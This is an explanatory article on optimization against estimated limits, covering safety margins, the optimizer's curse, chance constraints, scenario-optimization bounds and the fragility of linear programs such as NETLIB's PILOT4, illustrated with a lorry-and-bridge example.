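# Optimization against estimated constraints and failure at the constraint boundary

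## What it means to optimize against an estimated limit

Constrained optimization is the search for the best solution within given limits. For example, a trucking company might look for the heaviest load that a bridge will bear, or an investor for the highest return at a tolerable risk. The objective is the quantity being maximized or minimized. A constraint is a condition that a solution must meet, and a solution is feasible if it meets every constraint.

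Textbook optimization problems give exact limits, but in practice limits are usually measured, modelled or learned, so the optimizer works with an estimate of the true constraint. Good solutions tend to sit right at the limit, where a small error in the estimate can determine whether they are safe. It is less obvious whether optimization also systematically steers solutions toward regions where the estimate is wrong.

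### A lorry and a bridge

Suppose a haulier is paid by the tonne and must cross a bridge that engineers estimate can bear 40 tonnes. The estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, and its error has a standard deviation of 2 tonnes.

At a load of 30 tonnes, error in the estimated limit hardly matters. The lorry would be unsafe only if the true limit were at least five standard deviations below the estimate, which has a probability of about three in ten million if the errors are normal (bell-shaped). A better survey of the bridge would make no practical difference.

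At 40 tonnes the load equals the estimated limit, so the constraint is active and the load is on the constraint boundary. The load exceeds the true limit whenever the engineers' estimate is too high, which is half the time.

If better instruments cut the standard deviation of the error to 0.2 tonnes, a lorry loaded up to the estimate would still be too heavy half the time, but the average overload would fall from 1.6 tonnes to 0.16 tonnes. The smaller overload helps if the bridge only sags a little more under it, but not if the bridge breaks at its limit. The result of one half requires that the errors be symmetric and that the haulier choose the bridge and the load independently of the error. The second condition fails more easily than one might think.

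The obvious protection is a margin, a distance deliberately kept between the solution and the estimated limit. (An engineer's safety factor is one form of it.) With a margin m and normal errors of standard deviation σ, the probability of an overload is

Φ(−m/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A margin of one standard deviation, or 38 tonnes of load, cuts the probability from 50% to 16%. Two standard deviations, or 36 tonnes, cut it to 2.3%. The haulier pays for this with two or four tonnes of freight on every trip.

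The same margin gives less protection when the estimate is less certain. If a second bridge's limit is also estimated at 40 tonnes, but with a standard deviation of 5, a load of 38 tonnes has a 34% chance of being too heavy. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, found this problem in plans that use up a budget over time, such as maintenance schedules with a fixed number of crew-hours. In one set of strategies, the expected cost was always within the budget, yet several strategies had more than a 20% chance of exceeding it. Their remedy is a chance constraint, which limits the probability of an overrun rather than the average cost. When the uncertain quantities are the coefficients of a linear constraint, a chance constraint adds a term to the expected resource use that grows with the uncertainty. The Stanford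 lecture *Chance Constrained Optimization* calls a term of this kind an "extra margin".

### Why the best solution sits at a limit

The haulier loads up to the estimated limit of 40 tonnes because every extra tonne earns more money. No load below that limit can be the best one, because adding a little cargo would increase earnings and still be within the limit. The same reasoning applies to any objective that can always be improved by moving in some direction, so the best choice lies at a limit. It doesn't apply when the objective peaks inside the permitted region. For example, if the customer has only 25 tonnes to ship, the bridge's limit doesn't affect the load.

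Two standard results make this exact. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, write a problem as minimizing f₀(x) subject to constraints fᵢ(x) ≤ 0, and attach to each constraint a number λᵢ ≥ 0, its Lagrange multiplier. At an optimum, under conditions that convex problems usually meet,

λᵢ fᵢ(x) = 0.

This is complementary slackness. One of the two factors has to be zero, so a constraint with room to spare has a multiplier of zero, and a constraint with a positive multiplier is active. The multiplier also has a meaning of its own. Let uᵢ be the amount by which somebody loosens limit i, and p* the lowest value of the objective that is then attainable. Where p* changes smoothly with the limit,

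λᵢ = −∂p*/∂uᵢ.

The multiplier, which economists call the shadow price, is the improvement in the objective for each unit the limit is loosened. The lecture notes *Convex and Linear Optimization* use the example of a firm and its raw materials. The shadow price is what the firm would pay for one more unit of a material, and it is above zero only if the material is scarce.

In a small example from the same notes, the goal is to maximize x₁ + x₂, with neither variable negative, subject to x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 6 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 3. The best point is the corner x₁ = 4, x₂ = 1, where both limits are active and the total is 5. The shadow prices are 2/3 for the limit of 6 and 1/3 for the limit of 3, so raising the 6 to 7 increases the best total to 5⅔.

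Suppose the true limit was 6 but somebody had estimated it as 7. The optimum would look better by the shadow price, 2/3, but the solution would exceed the true limit by one unit. A similar error in a slack constraint would do no harm unless it was large enough to make that constraint active. So a shadow price also measures the apparent gain per unit of error that loosens a constraint.

In engineering design, optimization that ignores uncertainty usually pushes a design to its limits and leaves little or no room for modelling errors or manufacturing flaws, according to *Reliability Based Design Optimization with Equality Constraints* (2007). Any one constraint may well stay slack, however. In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) optimized two simulated chemical plants against a constraint that a model had learned from data. With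 safety margins in place, the learned constraint was active at 64% of the solutions for one plant and 70% for the other. Because the objectives were linear, some other limit, such as the permitted range of a variable, had presumably stopped the search first in the remaining cases.

### The optimizer's curse

The haulier with one bridge has only one estimate. Choosing among several options by their estimates introduces a different source of error, which James Smith and Robert Winkler named in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The option with the best estimate is, on average, worse than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased.

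Their simplest case has three options that are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with independent normal errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, and then picks the option with the highest estimate. The highest of three such draws averages 0.85. The analyst therefore expects 0.85 and gets nothing, though no single estimate was biased. (With ten options the figure is 1.54.)

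Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that takes one line. Write Vᵢ for the estimate of option i and μᵢ for its true value. Let s be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

V_s − μ_s ≥ V_s − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The first step holds because b is worth at least as much as s, and the second holds because the estimate for s is at least as high as the estimate for b. Since the estimates are unbiased, the last expression averages zero, so the disappointment on the left averages at least zero. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same kind of bias for decisions fitted to a sample of data, where it is related to overfitting in machine learning.

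The expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values lie far apart, because the truly best option is then usually chosen anyway, and its estimate is unbiased. The 2006 paper overstated this reduction. In *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the wrong numbers in their Figure 3 to a fault in the simulation. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally printed. The original result for three equal options was correct.

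Shared errors also weaken the curse. If all the estimates are too high or too low together, picking the highest doesn't favor options with larger overestimates, and the bias vanishes when the options are equally good.

The decision itself is often not a bad one. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the problem is an over-optimistic estimate of what the choice will bring. This is a fair description when all the estimates are about equally reliable, but when they are not, the ranking also becomes less reliable. A reader of Muehlhauser (2011), *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, gave an example with boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label of 50 coins. Nine others hold 45 coins each but have noisy labels, the highest of which is 60. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

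When the estimate is of a constraint, over-optimism can lead to a violation as well as disappointment. Suppose the haulier can choose among three bridges, each of which can bear 40 tonnes, and has an independent estimate of each limit with a standard deviation of 2 tonnes. The haulier picks the bridge with the highest estimate and loads the lorry up to that estimate. The load is safe only if all three estimates are too low, so the lorry is overloaded seven times in eight. On average, the load exceeds the bridge's limit by 1.7 tonnes. A safety margin also gives less protection when the bridge is chosen by its estimate. Loading the lorry to one standard deviation below the estimate leaves a 40% chance of overload, compared with 16% for a bridge that was not chosen by its estimate. With a margin of two standard deviations, the chances are 6.7% and 2.3%.

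Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, in which the decision-maker combines each estimate with prior knowledge and chooses using the results. Suppose experience shows that bridges of this kind bear 38 tonnes on average, with a standard deviation of 2. An estimate of 42 tonnes that is itself uncertain by 2 then becomes 40. If the prior is right, this removes the selection effect, however many bridges the haulier looked at. The haulier still needs a safety margin, because a load of exactly 40 tonnes will be too heavy for half the bridges with a corrected estimate of 40. Ben-Haim questions where the prior would come from in practice. The right correction also depends on whether the decision-maker wants a good estimate of the chosen option's value or a small loss from choosing wrongly, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) argues for randomized experiments.

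### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who warn against optimizing up to an estimated limit may be making any of three claims. The boundary claim is that solutions end up at the limit. The selection claim is that the search favours candidates whose estimation errors make them look better or safer than they are. The accuracy claim is that estimates are least accurate near the limit. These effects compound when they occur together, but each can occur without the others, and they call for different remedies.

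The example of one lorry and one bridge illustrates only the boundary claim. Nobody chooses among estimates, and the estimate need not be less accurate at 40 tonnes than elsewhere, yet half the lorries are too heavy. Smith and Winkler's three worthless options illustrate only selection, since that problem has no limit. The accuracy claim would apply if engineers had observed the bridge only under loads of up to 30 tonnes and extrapolated from there. Their predictions for loads near 40 tonnes would be poor even if every haulier stayed at 25. If they had tested at 39 and 41 tonnes instead, their predictions would be most accurate at the limit.

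The accuracy of the estimates depends on where the data lie. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes how aggressive optimization moves decisions away from the region where the estimates are reliable, which makes the estimates worse and leaves more error to exploit. The reliable region often ends short of the limit because the people who collected the data were cautious, but it does not have to.

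Selection can also be absent at a boundary, or favor safe solutions. Thind and colleagues give an example in which a solution is a pair of numbers u and v between 0 and 1. The true constraint is u + v ≤ 1, but the learned one omits u and requires only v ≤ 1. They add a margin that covers the model's error at about 90% of random points, which tightens the learned constraint to roughly v ≤ 0.1. Every objective in the example rewards a larger v, so every solution lands on the learned boundary. An objective that also rewards u leads to u = 1, which violates the true constraint, while one that penalizes u leads to u = 0, which is safe. With the same model and margin, the share of solutions that violate the true constraint can range from none to all, depending on the mix of objectives.

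Their experiments come closer than most to distinguishing the claims. On three simulated systems (the two chemical plants and a water network), solutions without a margin broke the true constraint in 48.8%, 36.6% and 50.7% of cases, close to the one half in the lorry example. Adding a margin that covered about 90% of random inputs barely reduced these figures, to 48.5%, 35.2% and 48.5%. For the two plants, they then compared the optimizer's solutions with points equally close to the learned boundary that no optimizer had chosen. The margin mostly held on the unchosen points, but on the optimizer's solutions coverage fell below 90% in 26 of 30 runs and once as low as 17%. If nearness to the boundary were the problem, the margin should have failed on both sets.

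That is good evidence that selection, rather than mere closeness to the limit, explains the failures, at least in these plants. It doesn't rule out one version of the accuracy claim, because the comparison points were matched to the solutions only by distance from the learned boundary. An optimizer with a linear objective tends to choose corners of the feasible region, where the model may have had little data.

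## What theory predicts about limits estimated from data

In the plant experiments, the safety margin mostly held at points the search hadn't selected, but the search found points where it failed. We can't tell from the experiments how often to expect this or how much data would prevent it. Probability theory gives exact answers in simple cases, and they depend mainly on how much freedom the optimizer has relative to the amount of data.

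### The violation at an active constraint

Let h(x) ≤ 0 be the true constraint and ĥ(x) ≤ 0 the estimated one. Thind and colleagues call the difference

s(x) = h(x) − ĥ(x)

the residual. A positive residual is optimistic, because x looks safer than it is. A negative residual is pessimistic, and can rule out solutions that are in fact safe.

Suppose the optimizer returns a solution x̂ that meets the estimated constraint with nothing to spare, so that ĥ(x̂) = 0. Then

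h(x̂) = s(x̂).

The true violation is the residual at the chosen point, and the optimizer used the estimated model to choose that point. The model's average error over all possible solutions is therefore a poor guide to safety.

If the choice of solution were independent of the errors, and the errors were symmetric, the solution would be unsafe half the time, like the lorry loaded to the estimated limit. When the choice depends on the errors, the solution can be unsafe more often but, under fairly mild conditions, not less often. To see why, let x* be the best truly feasible solution. Assume that no other feasible solution is as good, that the true constraint is active at x*, and that the optimizer knows the objective exactly.

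If the residual at x* is optimistic, x* passes the estimated check with room to spare, so the optimizer returns a solution at least as good as x*. That solution can't be x* itself, because x* is not on the estimated boundary. No other solution that satisfies the true constraint is as good, so the returned solution must violate it. When the error at x* is equally likely to be optimistic or pessimistic, this happens half the time.

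In the other half of cases, x* fails the check and the optimizer must choose another solution. With a single bridge, the only alternatives are lighter loads, which are safe, so the total share of unsafe choices stays at one half. With more options, an unsafe solution may have an optimistic error large enough to pass the check, and these cases raise the total above one half.

The haulier who loaded up to the highest of three independent estimates exceeded the limit seven times in eight. With m equally strong bridges and independent errors, the probability of exceeding the limit is 1 − 2⁻ᵐ, or 99.9% for ten bridges. If half the variance of each error is common to all the bridges, the probability is m/(m + 1), or 75% for three bridges and 91% for ten. If the errors are identical, it is one half, as with a single bridge.

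The argument does not hold if another limit stops the search first. This may partly explain why one of the plants had a violation rate well below one half.

### Many attractive plans

Even a good check can fail when a planner chooses among many plans. Suppose m plans all look more profitable than any safe plan because they break the limit. Each plan's true value exceeds the limit by two standard deviations of the check's error. A plan passes only if the error is in its favour and at least that large, which has a probability of Φ(−2), or 2.3%, if errors are normally distributed.

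For somebody who checks one plan, this is a fairly reliable test. But the optimizer will adopt a bad plan if any of the m passes, and with independent errors the probability of that is

1 − (1 − 0.023)ᵐ.

| Number of bad plans | Independent errors | Half the variance shared | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 21% | 13% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 90% | 38% | 2.3% |

The check is equally accurate throughout the table. With a hundred plans and independent errors, it still rejects about 98, but the optimizer has to find only one that passes.

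A moderately larger margin restores the protection. To bring the probability back to 2.3% with independent errors, the planner needs an extra margin of about 0.8 standard deviations for ten plans and 1.5 for a hundred. If the errors are normal, the margin grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of plans, so even a very large search doesn't require a huge margin. Errors with heavier tails (more extreme values) require a larger one.

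*Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) draws a related distinction between pointwise and uniform guarantees for cost estimates. A pointwise guarantee bounds the chance of an optimistic estimate for each decision separately, while a uniform guarantee bounds the chance that the estimate is optimistic for at least one decision. Only the uniform guarantee protects someone who picks a decision after seeing the estimates. In the example, the pointwise chance is 2.3%, and it rises to 90% when the planner is free to choose.

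### Optimizing under sampled constraints

Most designs can vary continuously, so there are infinitely many plans. Because neighbouring plans have nearly the same error, the number of plans is no longer a useful measure of how much freedom the search has. Campi and Garatti showed in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (2008) that the number of decision variables is a better measure for a large class of problems.

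They study a limit that depends on circumstances such as wind or demand. The optimizer uses a random sample of N circumstances to find the best solution that respects the limit in all of them. The solution's true violation V is the probability that it breaks the limit in a new circumstance.

The simplest case has one decision variable. Suppose a town builds a flood wall just high enough to have held back every flood in the last N years. If the yearly highest floods are independent and follow the same distribution, next year's is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 yearly highs, so it tops the wall with probability 1/(N + 1). With 100 years of records, that is about 1%.

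With d decision variables, the theorem states that

P(V > ε) ≤ Σᵢ₌₀ᵈ⁻¹ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The right-hand side is the probability of fewer than d successes in N independent trials, each of which succeeds with probability ε. The result requires the objective and the constraints to be convex, which for the constraints means that any mixture of two permitted solutions is also permitted. It also assumes, for simplicity, that every sampled problem has exactly one solution.

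The proof uses what Campi and Garatti call support constraints, which are sampled constraints whose removal changes the solution. A convex problem with d variables has at most d of them, however large the sample. A problem is fully supported if it has exactly d with probability one, and the bound is then an equality.

The mean violation of a fully supported problem follows from the same symmetry as in the flood example. Draw N + 1 circumstances and set one aside. The solution for the other N fails in that circumstance exactly when it would have been a support constraint in the problem with all N + 1. There are d support constraints among the N + 1, and each circumstance is equally likely to be one of them. So

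E[V] = d/(N + 1).

Integrating the formula for P(V > ε) over ε gives the same answer, since each of its d terms contributes 1/(N + 1). With ten variables and 100 samples, the mean violation is 10/101, or 9.9%.

To get the whole distribution, Campi and Garatti first look at problems with only d samples. Let F be the distribution of the violation α in such a problem. Now take m samples. A given group of d supports the solution if none of the other m − d samples breaks the solution that the group produces, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵈ. There are C(m, d) possible groups, all equally likely, and exactly one of them is the supporting group. Hence

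C(m, d) ∫₀¹ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵈ dF(α) = 1 for every m ≥ d.

The only distribution that satisfies all these equations is F(α) = αᵈ. Substituting it into the problem with N samples and counting only the cases with α above ε gives the formula. For problems that are not fully supported, the proof replaces the solution with a ball around it that grows until it touches d constraints. The ball violates at least as many constraints as its centre, so the formula becomes an upper bound.

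Comparison with a plan fixed in advance shows how much of this violation is due to selection. If a fixed plan fails in 10% of circumstances, it passes 100 random samples with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, about three in 100,000. An optimizer with ten variables and the same 100 samples returns a plan with at least that failure rate 45% of the time. Passing all 100 samples is therefore much weaker evidence for a plan fitted to them than for one fixed in advance.

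The number of variables measures how freely the optimizer can exploit luck in the sample, because each variable is a direction in which it can improve the solution until a sampled circumstance stops it. Once d circumstances, one per variable, have fixed the solution, the rest of the sample has no influence on it. With N samples, each additional variable adds 1/(N + 1) to the mean violation. The solution is nearly worthless when there are only as many samples as variables. With ten of each, the mean violation is 91%.

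The theorem is also reassuring, because the bound doesn't depend on the objective, the shape of the constraints or the distribution of the circumstances. With enough data, the violation stays small however strong the optimization. For ten variables, Campi and Garatti calculate that 2,942 samples are enough for a violation of at most 1%, with a confidence parameter of 10⁻⁵ (the probability of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the violation exceeds 1%). The number falls to 581 for a violation of 5% and rises to 29,513 for 0.1%. An earlier bound required 8,675 samples for 1%.

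Many problems have far fewer support constraints than variables, and the violation is then smaller too. In *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, Campi and Garatti (2016) fitted the smallest sphere around 1,000 random points in 100 dimensions, a problem with 101 variables, and only 28 points supported the sphere. With a confidence parameter of 10⁻⁶, the original theorem guarantees that at most 15.17% of new points will fall outside, while a bound based on the observed 28 support points gives 6.71%. The true figure was 3.67%. The bound would have been 5.97% if they had known in advance that there would be 28 support constraints, so the larger number of variables still loosens the bound slightly.

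These guarantees cover only sampling error. If an engineer draws thousands of winds from a computer model that understates gusts, the structure is safe against the model's winds but may not be safe against real ones. The samples must also be independent. The theorem bounds how often the solution fails, but not how large the failures are.

### Accuracy far from the data

In all the examples so far, the estimates were no worse near the limit than elsewhere. The accuracy claim, that they are worst there, is easiest to examine in ordinary linear regression. Fit a straight line to n measurements taken at x₁, …, xₙ, with independent errors of variance σ². The variance of the line's predicted value at a point x₀ is

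σ² [1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²],

where x̄ is the mean of the measured points. The first term shrinks as the data accumulate, and the second grows with the square of the distance from their centre.

Suppose engineers measure how far a bridge sags under loads of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 tonnes, and fit a straight line to the results by least squares. If the measurement errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the predicted sag is 0.45σ at 20 tonnes and 1.34σ at 40 tonnes, three times as large. With several variables, the variance grows fastest in the directions in which the data varied least. An optimal solution at a corner of the feasible region can easily lie far from the data in such a direction.

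However, the formula does not include the constraint. If the engineers measure at 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 tonnes instead, the two figures swap, and the prediction is best at 40 tonnes. A factory that has always run close to its emissions limit would have most of its data near that limit, so its model would be least reliable well below it, where errors rarely matter.

Even when estimates are worst at the boundary, this by itself makes violations larger but not more frequent, as with the single lorry.

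Poor accuracy does much more damage in combination with selection. Suppose the check's error is three times as large for the planner's bad plans because they lie far from the data. A plan that is over the limit by two of the old standard deviations is then over by only two thirds of a new one. Each plan's chance of passing rises from 2.3% to 25%, and with ten plans the chance that at least one passes rises from 21% to 95%. If half the bad plans were in well-measured territory and half in poorly measured territory, about eleven of every twelve that passed would come from the poorly measured half. In this sense, optimization does move solutions toward places where the estimate is wrong. This requires that some options be better measured than others and that breaking the limit bring some gain.

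The variance formula also assumes that a straight line is the right model. Suppose the bridge sags more per added tonne as the load approaches its limit. A line fitted to light loads then underestimates the sag at 40 tonnes, and repeating the same light tests won't reveal the mistake.

Extrapolation errors can also make a planner too cautious. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) describes a simulated planner that had to reach a goal past an obstacle without leaving a square workspace. In one version, a neural network estimated the distance to each limit after training only on the half of the workspace to the left of the obstacle, so it had to extrapolate to the goal and to part of the forbidden area. Its errors made the planner too cautious. In another version, the distances were exact but the planner's model of motion had an 80% error in speed, and the planner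 repeatedly broke its constraints. The experiment used one environment and five random seeds, so it shows only that errors in estimated constraints can cause excess caution, not how often they do.

### Accepting whatever passes

*The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes a systematic overvaluation that can occur without an optimizer. It arises when someone accepts an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. A satisficer is someone who takes an option that is good enough and stops looking for the best. Marks regards this curse as more general than two related ones, the optimizer's curse and the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overestimated the prize.

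A threshold lets through more favourable errors than unfavourable ones, so the errors of the accepted plans no longer average zero. For a plan exactly at the limit, with a normal error, the average error given that it passes is 0.8 standard deviations in the favourable direction. For one of the planner's bad plans, two standard deviations over the limit, it is 2.4. If the errors are unbiased for every plan, any cut-off that rejects some plans because of their errors has this effect, even if the cut-off isn't positive.

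A satisficer is still safer than an optimizer, because many of the plans it accepts lie well inside the limit, where an overestimate does no harm. Suppose the plans' true distances from the limit are normally distributed, centred on the limit, and spread as widely as the estimation errors. The first plan that passes then breaks the true limit 25% of the time, while a passing plan chosen because it lies right at the estimated limit breaks it 50% of the time. Moving solutions to the boundary therefore doubles the risk in this example, even though the threshold's bias is present in both cases.

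### When the pattern fails

The clearest exception is an interior optimum, where the constraint is slack and moderate errors in estimating it do no harm. *Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints* (Sun, 2021) proves a version of this for public programmes with a fixed budget and uncertain costs per recipient. If the best eligibility rule leaves part of the budget unspent, a safety margin that shrinks at a suitable rate as the sample grows eventually produces a rule that stays within budget and achieves the best attainable benefit.

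If the budget binds, no method can guarantee both finding the best rule and staying within budget under all plausible conditions. Sun's impossibility theorem relies on populations so alike that a method can't reliably tell them apart, even with a large sample. The best rule in one population uses up the budget exactly, but the same rule slightly exceeds the budget in another. Any method that finds the best rule in the first population will therefore often overspend in the second.

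Shared errors are another exception, though only to the selection effect. If the shared error is favourable enough, all hundred of the planner's bad plans pass, and comparing them does not reveal the error.

Cautious estimates can prevent most violations if they account for the optimizer's search. Sun does this by adding a margin proportional to the standard error of each rule's estimated cost, with a multiplier based on the most favourable error among all the rules under consideration. Sun tested the margin in 500 simulated samples based on an experiment in which Oregon offered public health insurance by lottery. The optimizer could set separate income thresholds for households with no children, one child, or more. Without the margin, the chosen rules exceeded the budget in 35.4% of samples according to Sun's table (the text gives 19.4%). With it, they did so in 8%, somewhat above the target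 of 5%, but they lost 60% of the attainable health benefit on average, compared with 6% without the margin.

Ample data also help, but they reduce the size of a violation more reliably than its frequency. Sun gives an example in which a benefit goes to everyone below an income threshold, and people in a middle band of incomes cost nothing. The budget exactly covers everyone below the band, so the best threshold is at the top of the band. In any sample, the estimated cost of the people below the band will be slightly too low or slightly too high. If it is too low, money seems to be left over, and the optimizer sets the threshold above the band and overspends. If it is too high, the threshold stops short of the band, and nobody in the band gets the benefit. A larger sample reduces the amount of overspending, but the probability of overspending stays near one half.

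The same holds for over-optimism about costs. Liu and colleagues point out that the chance that the chosen decision does worse than its estimate doesn't vanish with more data, but the chance that it does worse by more than a fixed amount falls exponentially, at least when the set of options isn't too complex. According to *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, the average bias is typically proportional to 1/n for a sample of size n. So it soon becomes small compared with ordinary sampling error, which shrinks only as 1/√n.

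An analyst can also hold back part of the sample and test only the finished solution on it. The errors in the held-back data are then unrelated to the choice of solution, so the test is unbiased. Holding back data leaves a smaller sample for finding the solution, however. The test also becomes less reliable if the analyst keeps revising the solution until it passes, because the held-back data have then become part of the search.

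Finally, feedback can correct the estimates. If the analyst records what happened at the chosen solution and refits the model, an optimistic error at that point largely disappears, and the next search can't exploit it. This helps a maintenance crew that runs over its hours one month and plans better the next, but it can't prevent a failure on the first attempt, such as a bridge collapsing the first time it is crossed.

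Feedback can also mislead because it usually comes only from accepted options. *Naive Calibration* (2022) analyses an entrepreneur whose estimates of project returns are unbiased, but who sees outcomes only for the projects that looked good enough to start. On average, these projects do worse than estimated. The entrepreneur concludes that the estimates are too high and requires higher estimates before starting new projects, which increases the apparent bias.

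Suppose true returns and estimation errors are both normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of one, and a project is worthwhile if its expected return is above zero. Accepting every project with a positive estimate is then already the right policy, but the accepted projects fall short of their estimates by 0.56 on average. If the entrepreneur raises the threshold to 0.56, the average shortfall becomes 0.76. If the entrepreneur keeps raising the threshold to match the latest shortfall, it settles at about 0.87, and 27% of projects are started instead of half. For a safety limit, the same mistake would lead to too much caution, and it would be hard to notice because rejected plans are never carried out to see whether they were safe.

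## Linear programs with slightly wrong coefficients

In linear programming, one of the most widely used kinds of optimization, an error of a tenth of a percent in the coefficients can spoil the solution of a real planning problem. The theory so far does not establish how much error this takes.

A linear program minimizes a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums of the same variables:

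minimize cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b.

The vector x holds the decisions, such as how much of each product a factory should make. Each row of A lists how much of one resource a unit of each product uses, b lists the amounts available, and c lists the costs. Many of these numbers are inexact. In *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization*, Nemirovski (2012) gives forecasts of future demand and measurements of raw materials as examples. He adds that carrying out a decision inexactly has the same effect as a wrong coefficient. If a plant runs a process 0.1% harder than planned, the process uses 0.1% more of each resource, as it would if its coefficients had been 0.1% too low.

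### Why the optimum can be found at a corner

With two variables, the permitted region is a polygon. Some direction always improves a linear objective, so the search continues until it reaches an edge. It then moves along the edge in whichever direction doesn't make the objective worse, until a second limit stops it at a corner. With n variables, the same procedure ends when n independent limits are active, counting simple bounds such as x ≥ 0. If the problem has a best solution and the region has any corners, at least one corner is optimal. Sometimes several corners tie, and the points between them are equally good.

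The solution to a linear program tends to lie on many limits at once. PILOT4, a problem from Stanford's Systems Optimization Laboratory, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. At a corner of the feasible region, 1,000 limits must be active, so at least 590 variables must be at one of their bounds.

PILOT4 is a linear program in NETLIB, a public collection of problems for testing solvers. Its *LP/DATA README* gives the optimal values that different solvers found for PILOT4, and these values agree to eight significant digits. The problem's coefficients are probably much less accurate than that.

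### Constraint 372

Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in *Robust Optimization*, examine one constraint of PILOT4 in detail. Constraint 372 requires a weighted sum of 28 variables to be at least 23.387. In the optimal solution that the commercial solver CPLEX found, 20 of these variables are zero. The other eight contribute as follows:

| Variable | Coefficient | Value in the solution | Product |
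|---|---|---|---|
| x₈₈₀ | 1 | 104,958.3 | 104,958.3 |
| x₈₂₇ | −8.598819 | 6,240.5 | −53,660.8 |
| x₈₇₀ | −1.712592 | 14,250.0 | −24,404.4 |
| x₈₇₁ | −0.401597 | 25,910.0 | −10,405.4 |
| x₈₂₈ | −1.88789 | 3,624.6 | −6,842.9 |
| x₈₄₉ | −0.031883 | 174,397.0 | −5,560.3 |
| x₈₂₆ | −15.79081 | 255.6 | −4,036.3 |
| x₈₂₉ | −1.362417 | 18.2 | −24.8 |

The negative products add up to −104,934.9. Together with the 104,958.3 from x₈₈₀ this leaves 23.4, so the constraint is active.

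A coefficient like −8.598819 looks like a measurement or a forecast, and Ben-Tal and colleagues assume that such numbers are right to three or four digits at most. They treat the coefficient 1 as exact, since it probably reflects the structure of the model. If all seven negative coefficients are really 0.1% larger in size, the negative products grow by 0.1% of 104,934.9, which is 104.9. The sum then falls from 23.4 to −81.5, and the shortfall is about 450% of the required amount. (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, print the error behind this figure as 0.01%, but that would reduce the sum by only 10.5.)

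All seven errors are unlikely to take their worst values together, so Ben-Tal and colleagues also drew 1,000 sets of independent random errors, uniformly distributed between −0.1% and +0.1%. The constraint failed in half the draws, and in 18% of them the shortfall was more than 150% of the required amount. They report a mean violation of 125%, which matches the products in the table if the mean covers only the failing draws. Counting the other draws as zero would give about 63%.

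Smaller errors would reduce the size of the failures but not their frequency, as with the lorry loaded to a bridge's estimated limit. With errors of 0.01%, the average violation would be 12.5% instead of 125%.

The size of the failure comes from cancellation. If every uncertain coefficient can be wrong by a fraction ε, the worst violation of an active constraint, as a share of the right-hand side, is

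ε · Σⱼ|aⱼxⱼ| / |b|,

where the sum runs over the uncertain terms. When all the terms are uncertain and have the same sign, they add up to b, so a 0.1% error causes a violation of at most 0.1%. In constraint 372, the uncertain terms are nearly 4,500 times as large as the right-hand side, and they magnify the error by that factor.

Ben-Tal and colleagues conclude that errors of this size can make the solution practically meaningless. Whether that conclusion is fair depends on what the constraint represents. A shortfall of 105 units is 450% of the 23.4 required, but only 0.1% of the 105,000 on each side of the balance. If the 23.4 is a fuel reserve that a power system needs, the plan fails badly. If the constraint is an accounting balance with some tolerance, a correction of 0.1% might go unnoticed.

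### Ninety test problems

Because a single constraint might be unusual, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) studied 90 NETLIB problems in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*. They treated all coefficients in equality constraints as exact, along with any inequality coefficient that could be written as a fraction with a denominator of 100 or less. They treated all other coefficients as uncertain. They solved each problem with the original coefficients, then changed the uncertain ones at random by up to 0.01% and checked whether the solution still met the constraints.

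In 13 of the 90 problems, the solution violated some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. In six of those, the violation exceeded 100%, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000%. The PILOT4 figure must come from a constraint other than 372, because errors of 0.01% can cause a violation of at most 45% in constraint 372.

In the other 77 problems, or 86%, no violation was larger than 50%, but the solutions may still have violated constraints by smaller amounts. If a solution has ten active constraints that each hold half the time, and their errors are independent, it meets all ten in about one draw in a thousand. In most of the problems, the violations may have been too small to matter.

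The rule for choosing which coefficients to treat as uncertain is a guess based on how the numbers look. An awkward decimal may be an exact unit conversion, and a round 0.5 may be a rough estimate. Leaving out equality constraints is reasonable, because an equation usually can't hold for every value of an uncertain coefficient, but it also removes a possible source of trouble.

Ordóñez and Freund (2002), in *Computational Experience and the Explanatory Value of Condition Numbers for Linear Optimization*, measured fragility differently. They asked how small a change in the data would leave a problem, or its dual (the companion problem whose solution gives the shadow prices), with no feasible solution. By this measure, 72% of the NETLIB problems were ill-conditioned as written, but only 19% were after CPLEX's routine pre-processing. Much of the fragility therefore came from how people had written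 the problems. For example, if a model lists the same equation twice, even a tiny change to one copy can make the two contradict each other.

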